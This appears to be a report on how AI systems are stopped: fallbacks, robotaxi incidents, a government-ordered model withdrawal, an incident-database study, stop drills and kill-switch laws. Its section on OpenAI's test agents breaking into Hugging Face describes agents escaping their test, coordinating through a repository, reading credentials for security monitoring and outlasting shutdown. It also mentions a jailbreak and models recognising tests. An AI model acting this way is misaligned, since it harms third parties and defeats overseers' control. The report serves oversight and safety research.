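Sorting takes time too. If the staff spend a minute reading each request to find the urgent ones, sorting uses 1,000 of their 1,200 working minutes an hour, leaving enough time to answer 40 requests. Having customers sort themselves by ticking a box that says "I think I have the wrong medicine" takes much less staff time. Some will tick it to jump the queue, but the staff can handle 140 false claims an hour before a real one has to wait.

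Some jobs are too large for any number of staff to take over. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, which Stripe estimated would have taken a team more than two months by hand. If the model became unavailable halfway through such a job, the realistic choices would be to continue with another model or to wait. The fallback plan would mainly need to keep the half-changed code out of use.

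### Staff who are out of practice

The 20 people at the pharmacy may also be worse at the job than they were before the agent arrived. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the underlying problem. An automated system takes over the routine work that keeps people's skills up, then returns control to them when something unusual happens and they need more skill than before.

The Air France crash of 1 June 2009 shows how a well-planned degradation can fail when the people who take over haven't practised for the situation. Ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched, as designed, to a mode without automatic protection against stalling. A pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators pointed to the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high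 altitude.

There is some evidence of the same problem with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Patients and workloads may also have changed between the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

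The pharmacy can keep its staff in practice by giving them a small share of ordinary requests every day. It should also rehearse the switch by turning the agent off for an hour on a quiet morning, when only 300 requests come in and at most 60 will be left waiting at the end. The rehearsal can expose problems, such as half the staff no longer having a login for the order system, before there is an emergency. It also lets the company measure the effects of a false stop. People who have seen the fallback work will probably be quicker to use it.

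### Driverless cars

A driverless car can't hand its work to a queue, and switching it off in traffic creates an obstacle. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls its version of a safe state a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3, the system may rely on a human driver to take over when prompted. At level 4, which includes today's robotaxis, the car has to reach that condition by itself.

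A "minimal" risk can still be high. Depending on the fault, the car might stop in its lane or pull over first. Pulling over is usually safer, because a stationary car in a lane may cause a collision.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

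The rule to clear the road after a minor collision was reasonable, but the software applied it because it had misclassified the collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

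One possible rule is that a self-driving car should stay where it is and ask a person whenever it is unsure. Waymo's robotaxis did something like this in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city.

#### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait at the junction until they get an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. In a larger one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up.

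Waymo faced the same problem as the pharmacy, with cars in place of customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars each need 30 seconds of help once every four hours. Two remote workers can cover that on average. If each car instead needs help at a dark junction every five minutes, the company needs 80 workers. Waymo could plan for a small staff only as long as the cars needed help at different times, and the power cut caused them to need it at the same time.

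The fullest timeline comes from Waymo's (2026) answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. From about 3 p.m., Waymo recalled some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number. At 5:46, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55, nearly an hour after the surge began, and the mayor's messages continued for three hours.

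Suspending the service stopped new trips but didn't clear the streets. Cars already out still had to park somewhere or cross dark junctions to reach a depot. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case. A fleet is in a safe state when every car is parked out of the way, and the company has to start working towards that while its staff can still keep up.

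By Waymo's count, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo said ordinary traffic caused some of these stops, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which looks like a count of stops mistaken for a count of cars. Its figure for cars that someone had to retrieve is closer to Waymo's account: at least 63, or just under 4% of the stops.

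The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm they did. SFCTA reported that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for firefighters and police, so the most urgent requests were delayed too.

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him, since the lights had been failing for five hours before the backlog formed. But the software also requested confirmations that the cars mostly didn't need, and Waymo has changed both its operations and its software. A sudden rise in requests about dark lights now triggers an internal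 alert, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. This should help in the next power cut, though less so in an earthquake, when cars may need confirmation because of debris in the road.

California's regulators asked for explanations. Waymo gave the utilities commission few details at a conference on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the numbers three weeks later. It also argued that the event raised no safety issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. The DMV said it was developing rules for remote operators of driverless fleets, according to CBT News, a trade publication. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and described a new system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how many remote workers it had for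 each car, the figure needed to judge whether the fallback could cope next time.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Waymo controlled its own fleet, but companies that build on another company's model can lose access to it through no fault of their own. Fable 5's users lost access three days after its release.

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, reported a way around some of the model's safeguards. Amazon told US officials on Thursday 11 June. At 1 p.m. Eastern time the next day, someone from the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and the related, restricted model Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A government official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company.

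The models were still running when the 90 minutes ended. The formal order, an export-control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m., more than seven hours after the first deadline. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but complied.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but it applied to them everywhere, including inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. The order also left little room for a gentler stop, such as closing the model to new work and letting running jobs finish, because some of those jobs belonged to foreign nationals.

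The withdrawal could have been broader, but Anthropic's other models stayed available. GitHub (2026), which had offered Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant, told customers that Opus 4.8 and two smaller Claude models were unaffected.

#### What the users did

The developer theahura (2026) writes in *Tech Things* that they were making a computer game that evening when the agent reported that its model no longer existed. They suspected a login problem, then a usage limit, and switched to another way of paying for access. When that failed, they searched their own harness for a fault until a friend told them the government had banned Fable. A message giving the real reason would have saved them the search.

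Other developers found that automated work had stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A harness that had saved the conversation and files could continue with another model, but one that worked only with Fable 5 could not continue until someone rewrote it.

New sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while programs that requested Fable 5 by name received errors, according to Claude Marketplaces, a directory of Claude add-ons. The errors were inconvenient, but they prevented an unnoticed switch to a weaker model. Someone chatting with a model may soon notice a change, but a program that checks contracts overnight would pass on the weaker model's answers without flagging them.

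In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the consultancy Gartner advised companies not to leave this choice to Anthropic's automatic switching. It suggested ranking each affected process by its importance to the business, how independently it runs, whether its actions can be undone and how much it depends on the particular model. It also advised pausing work that can't tolerate lower quality, and said that work only the strongest model could do well enough may have to go back to people.

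Gartner thought the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few companies could have dismissed staff or let skills lapse in that time, and most had used Opus 4.8 the week before. The same order a year after release could have done far more damage.

Some customers looked for a fallback that nobody could withdraw, such as an open-weight model that they could download and run on their own computers. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that shares in the Chinese developer z.ai rose by over 30% on the Monday after the withdrawal, when it released a new open-weight model. The leading Chinese models were also much cheaper. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, against $50 for Fable 5, though DeepSeek said it was three to six months behind the best models.

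Running the model itself is a sensible backup for a company worried about continuity. But the developer can then no longer refuse requests or repair a fault for every user, which removes one of the places where someone could stop a dangerous system. The company running the model has to provide the stop itself.

#### The return

Access came back in steps. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The outage had lasted nearly 19 days. Anthropic restored access through its own services first, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow as quickly as possible.

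Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sent those requests to Opus 4.8, the model's weaker predecessor. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so some programmers were switched to the weaker model more often than before. Perez thinks existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely leave out this kind of conditional, step-by-step reopening.

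Customers also had to decide when to switch back. Cosmic, which sells website software with built-in agents, told users in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that agents it had moved to Opus 4.8 would stay on that model until someone changed the setting. That avoids a second unannounced model change, but a customer who missed the notice could still be using the fallback months later without knowing it.

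## How often are harmful AI systems stopped, and how can a stop be tested?

Fable 5 went offline within hours because a government demanded it, but most AI systems that do harm keep running, at least among the cases that become public. Perez examined 1,400 recorded incidents and found that in about 80% of those where AI was central to the harm, no person or mechanism stopped the system. This appears to be the first such count, and the result depends on how a stop is defined.

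### What 1,400 incidents show

The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit organisation's public catalogue of harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop categories, then sorted the other 1,400 without changing the categories.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first sorting without access to each other's answers. They classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

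| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Built-in cut-offs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, account for only 13% of the 241 stops. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist posts.

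Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. A security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016 therefore counts as not stopped, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days. But Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, does count. The two cases are hard to distinguish, since both decisions came after the injury and could prevent only later ones.

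### What was missing

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible only with something that was missing. Perez sorted these incidents by whether that was legal or institutional authority, or technology that someone would have had to build.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
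|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Type of system** | | | |
| Acts only on request or by reflex | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is a typical case of missing authority. It would have been easy to switch off, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. Researchers documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges let its use continue.

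Perez judged none of the 1,213 incidents impossible to stop in principle, but this standard is generous because it includes stops that would have needed new technology. For example, in 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras couldn't distinguish from the bright sky. Perez classifies this as a case where the technology for a stop was missing, because the necessary real-time hazard detection didn't exist yet.

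Perez's agentic group includes any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, so self-driving cars and patrolling robots qualify. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology for a stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. The table therefore provides little evidence about agents that pay invoices or write code.

More autonomous systems were more likely to be stopped. The rate was 18% for the least autonomous group, 23% for systems that assist a decision and 32% for agentic ones, and the pattern remained after Perez controlled for the type of harm. Perez doesn't know whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Licensing may also have contributed, since a regulator can suspend a robotaxi company's permit but has nothing comparable to suspend when someone makes a deepfake.

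### How reliable the count is

The database contains only publicly reported incidents, and a stop that works without attracting attention rarely makes the news. If another 1,000 systems had been stopped before anyone reported them, the share without a stop would fall from 80% to 44%. Nobody knows how many unreported stops there were, so the 80% doesn't measure the chance that a harmful system will keep running.

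The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. These figures slightly overstate the models' reliability, because most incidents had no stop and two coders would often agree by chance. Perez's chance-corrected scores imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 63% on the first question and 41% on the second.

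Perez deposited the rules for resolving the disagreements before applying them, but after looking at how the models had disagreed on 200 incidents. One person made the final decision in the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, five needed correcting.

The 80% figure holds up fairly well. Resolving the contested cases the other way raises it to about 86%, and the main patterns remain when only the incidents on which both models agreed are counted. The split between missing authority and missing technology is less reliable, because it has no agreement figure and Perez treated harmful content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal problem throughout. Someone who thinks these cases mainly lack a reliable filter would classify many of them as missing technology instead. Perez also hadn't committed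 to the breakdown by type of harm beforehand, so it is exploratory.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a stopping problem

The database snapshot ends two months before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident is probably the best-documented case of people trying to stop software agents. OpenAI published a technical report with times for most of the steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so that part of the timeline relies on the company's own account.

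| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a test run. On-call staff advise that it doesn't need stopping |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected software repository offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source |
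| 19 July, 12:03 | A third alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | The two companies find the connection |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

#### At Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It ended the attack two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents were inside for about two and a half days in all, so most of that time came after the first detection.

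Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* attributes some of the delay to people missing the warning signs. Hugging Face's software had connected the signs, but the result didn't get staff's attention, and nobody reacted to several days of blocked attempts. The agents got in on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

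It isn't clear how much of the attack the cut-off ended. METR found that activity had begun to wind down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs terminated for reasons METR doesn't know. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, in which the last of about 17,600 recovered actions came at 14:14 on 13 July.

Hugging Face could stop the agents only on its own systems. OpenAI's tests continued, and six days later agents were gaining access to OpenAI's internal systems.

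#### At OpenAI

On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the company's security monitoring tool. The alert concerned unusual use of internal accounts, and staff only later connected it with the tests. The alert also arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends.

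The decision on 27 June mattered more than those five hours. Responders had already traced the alert to a test run whose agents were using the repository as a message board. They could have stopped the run two weeks before any agent reached Hugging Face's systems. In Perez's scheme, this would count as a stop that responders had available but did not use.

OpenAI says that even after the second alert, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the message board. It accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

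An earlier stop might not have prevented the intrusion. The halt on 5 July didn't prevent it, because the agents found another way out once the tests resumed. A stop on 27 June would have helped only if staff had used the time to understand why the agents were communicating.

OpenAI also needed several attempts to stop everything. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving that family of models had been shut down. Six days later they found another checkpoint (a saved version of the model) still running with little traffic. The company is now writing rules on which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause or terminate a run.

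#### Why the source took days to find

The agents had worked through third parties' computers, so the traffic didn't lead directly back to OpenAI. Hugging Face's analysis was also slow at first because commercial AI models refused to process the logs, which contained real attack commands. The company then switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

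On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that its data was affected. The alert two days later seemed unrelated. Then OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

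Each company had part of the evidence, and connecting it took about a week after the attack ended. Dubach recommends giving whoever is responsible for an incident a tested way to contact an affected third party. He also argues that a run should stop whenever it crosses a security boundary, even if the agents' behavior is scientifically interesting.

### What developers publish about stopping

Customers choosing an AI agent can rarely find out how well its stop works, so they usually have to test it themselves. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed agents, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety fields (56%). This figure doesn't show how many agents lack a good stop, because a developer may have one and not describe it.

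### Finding a stop that has quietly broken

An emergency stop may go unused for years, and a broken one looks the same as a working one until someone needs it. Chemical plants therefore run scheduled proof tests, in which staff trigger the automatic shutdown system and repair whatever fails.

Suppose hidden faults appear at an average rate of λ per year and staff test the system every T years. A fault will on average appear halfway between two tests and stay hidden for the other half of the interval. When faults are rare, the chance that the stop is broken at the moment someone needs it is therefore roughly

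λT / 2

If an agent's stop mechanism breaks once every five years on average, its failure rate λ is 0.2 per year. Testing it once a year leaves about a 10% chance that it won't work in an emergency. Testing it every month reduces that chance to less than 1%.

This assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose the monthly test checks only that the main agent halts, and misses the one-fifth of faults that affect sub-agents and scheduled jobs. Over five years without a fuller test, those faults alone create an average chance of a failed stop of 0.2 × 0.2 × 5 / 2, or 10%. The narrow monthly test is no better than a complete annual one.

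Industrial plants face the same problem with large emergency valves. Closing one fully may halt production, so staff often move it partway to check that it isn't stuck. This doesn't show whether the valve can close tightly, which a valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to do. Pausing an agent for a second is a similar partial test, because it doesn't show whether the operator can revoke the agent's credentials.

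A valve corrodes gradually, but a stop for an AI agent is most likely to break when someone changes the harness, replaces the model or connects a new account. The operator should therefore test the stop after each of these changes as well as on a schedule.

Software companies also test their systems by causing failures deliberately. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with any problems. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a scheme that applies this approach to security controls. Staff check each control before it goes into use and inject artificial events to see whether it responds. They treat a failed control as seriously as a breach and review it without blaming anyone.

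### Running a drill

A drill can use the live agent or a copy. A copy is safer, since no real money moves if the stop fails, but it may lack a forgotten sub-agent or old credential that would cause trouble in the live system. One reasonable approach is to test harmful scenarios on a copy, then stop the live agent at a quiet time while it is doing ordinary work.

To measure stop latency, the tester needs to count the agent's outputs where they arrive. For example, the agent might send a numbered line to an outside server every second. The last number to arrive shows when the agent actually stopped, even if the harness reports a different time.

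The drill should also test the people who have to respond. Kaspersky recommends measuring how quickly key staff respond at night and on weekends, and OpenAI's three alerts show why. If the tester phones the on-call employee to announce the start, the drill won't measure how long it takes to notice a problem, which can be the longest part of the delay.

After the stop, the tester checks every sub-agent and scheduled job against a list, then restarts the agent to see whether it resumes without losing or repeating work. A drill can't measure the rate of false stops, because every stop in it is deliberate. The operator has to count false stops in normal use and note how much work was lost each time. Six a month may be healthy if each wastes ten minutes. A count of zero could mean that the agent works well or that people are afraid to stop it.

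### A test record for the invoice agent

In this invented drill, a copy of the invoice agent uses a test account at the bank. It has handed work to three sub-agents and scheduled four payments for later in the day. At 6 a.m. on a Sunday, the tester makes it send a payment to a wrong account every 20 seconds. The clerk on call knows a drill will happen this month but not when.

| Measure | Target | Result |
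|---|---|---|
| First wrong payment to alert | 2 min | 4 min |
| Alert to clerk pressing stop | 5 min | 5 min |
| Pressing stop to last wrong payment | 10 s | 2 min 40 s |
| Total stop latency | 7 min 10 s | 11 min 40 s |
| Sub-agents that stopped at once | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Scheduled payments cancelled | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Unfinished invoices resumed correctly | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| False stops in the past month | Under 15 min lost each | 6, averaging 10 min |

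The agent made 36 wrong payments, 28 of them before the clerk pressed stop. The other eight came from a sub-agent on another server, which finished its batch after the harness had reported that everything had stopped. A faster alert would prevent the most harm, since meeting the two-minute target would have avoided six payments. The false report also needs fixing urgently, because in a real emergency the clerk would have trusted it and left while payments were still going out.

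The fourth scheduled payment went out at 3 p.m. A tester who stopped recording when the wrong payments ended would have missed it, so the drill has to last until the last scheduled job is due. The invoice that didn't resume correctly was paid twice, which suggests that the harness didn't save a request number before sending the payment. Staff should repeat the drill once they have repaired these faults.

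### What a passed drill cannot show

Even a long series of successful drills leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a stop works in 20 drills out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 drills without a failure. An operator can run that many automatically on a copy of the system, but it is impractical to repeat a drill that often if it involves waking the clerk.

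A drill also tests only the programs on the tester's list. Even if OpenAI's staff had confirmed on 23 July that every version of the model they knew about was off, the one they found on 29 July would still have been running. Testers can look for programs missing from the list by, for example, checking which credentials are still in use after everything has supposedly stopped.

In a real emergency, the fault that makes a stop necessary may also disable the stop, which won't happen in a drill unless the tester arranges it. The agent may also behave differently in a drill, since some models can tell when they are being tested. Cutting off the agent's access from outside should work whether or not it recognizes the test, but a drill that relies on the agent to wind down its own work shows only how it behaved that time.

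The decision to stop is the hardest part to rehearse. In the invoice drill, the payments were obviously wrong and stopping them had no downside. OpenAI's responders on 27 June had ambiguous evidence about a test that colleagues wanted to finish, and they might have passed a purely technical drill the day before. A company could use that alert as an exercise by giving its on-call staff the same facts on a Saturday, without telling them what happened next, and recording whether they stop the run.

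## Who must provide a stop, and who may use it?

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test run on 27 June, but no American law written for AI let anyone outside the company order them to. Perez asks four questions about any rule on stopping: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in weighing that evidence.

Anyone may press an escalator's stop button to halt the steps. A trapped rider is reason enough, and recognising one takes no expertise. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was able to cut off access, but it was unsettled whether the company or the government should decide. The two sides also disagreed about whether a known way around the model's safeguards was sufficient evidence for restricting it, and about who should have the last word on its safety.

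### What forty rules require

Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement on stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing the narrow problem of users in distress. Counting them as one rule changes the share to seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as the vehicle rules California used to suspend Cruise's robotaxi permits, so the count understates regulators' power over some AI systems.

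Most of the seven laws restrict a service and leave the system running. Under the California law, for example, a company that licenses out its AI system must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if it knows the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. Other customers' copies keep running. Only three of the laws provide a way to stop a system in operation.

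| Law | Who may stop the system or order a stop | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The person overseeing a high-risk system, and the organisation using it | The overseer's judgement, or the organisation's "reason to consider" that there is a risk |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
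| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and the responsible state agencies | A serious incident |

None of the forty fully covers how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may restart. If the invoice agent malfunctioned, no law would specify whether the bank or the harness's supplier should act first, or who should confirm that the payments have stopped. One of the Chinese measures partly covers preservation. It requires providers to store the records when they stop a human-like chatbot service because of a major security threat.

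### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, but the rule usually wouldn't cover an agent that pays a company's suppliers.

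The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the provider of a system that controls, say, part of a power grid has to work out what should take over after a stop.

Under Article 26(5), the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Perez objects that the deployer judges for itself whether it has such reason. An employer that would have to sort 5,000 applications by hand if it stopped using the system has a motive to find the evidence insufficient.

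Public authorities may not press the stop button themselves, but they have slower powers. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and the company must comply within 15 working days at most. The Act defines a recall to include disabling the system. The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model (one with many different uses) to restrict or withdraw it. Refusing can bring a fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

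A company can also become legally responsible for providing a stop without having the technical means to do so. Suppose a software firm buys access to a hiring system, modifies it substantially and sells it under its own name. The firm legally becomes the system's provider, but the original company may still run the model on its own servers. The Act requires the original company to give the firm technical help, but mainly with certifying the system. The firm should therefore get a right to an emergency stop written into its contract.

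The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company needs to check the amended timetable for its type of system before assuming that either duty already applies.

### South Korea and the American standard

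In South Korea, the head of any central agency can demand that a developer, provider or user stop an AI system immediately, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. This makes the shutdown power look stronger than the EU's, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. No dedicated body coordinates the agencies' demands. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only to fund research into how it might work.

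In the United States, the standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary risk framework. Under item MANAGE 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms for superseding, disengaging or deactivating an AI system that doesn't perform as intended, and should put someone in charge of them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill isn't law. Perez, writing in October, reports that it was referred to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity.

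The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
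- shut the system down

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) also lists throttling among the required abilities. In the bill itself, however, throttling is one of several graduated measures that the Secretary must consider but need not require in the final rule. Others include disabling one capability and moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. Moving work this way would have suited Fable 5's users, since Opus 4.8 was still available.

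#### When the government could order a stop

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The government wouldn't always have to wait for that much harm, because the definition also includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor, and loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

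The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The exclusion is reasonable for a test that stays contained, but the intrusion at Hugging Face began in a test. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied, and the government could have replied that the agents had left the controlled environment. The published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, so its drafters may not have considered such a case.

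The June withdrawal of Fable 5 probably wouldn't have qualified either, because the government had evidence of a way around the safeguards, not of an incident. Requiring an incident first protects companies from speculative orders but also prevents the government from acting on a credible warning.

#### What happens after an order

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its telemetry (automatic records of its operation). It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify compliance, for instance through an inspection, and report to Congress. This separate check is one of the bill's best features because harnesses sometimes produce false confirmations.

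The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the stop stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system, so a company that has fixed the fault has no defined way to get permission to restart it.

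Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. If a company earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, the $20 million fine would be about 14 times its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine out of revenue. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would matter more for a company of that size.

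#### Other bills in Congress

By mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues had noted two more federal kill-switch proposals, Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Congressman Kean. Some current proposals only require companies to have the switch, while others also let officials order its use.

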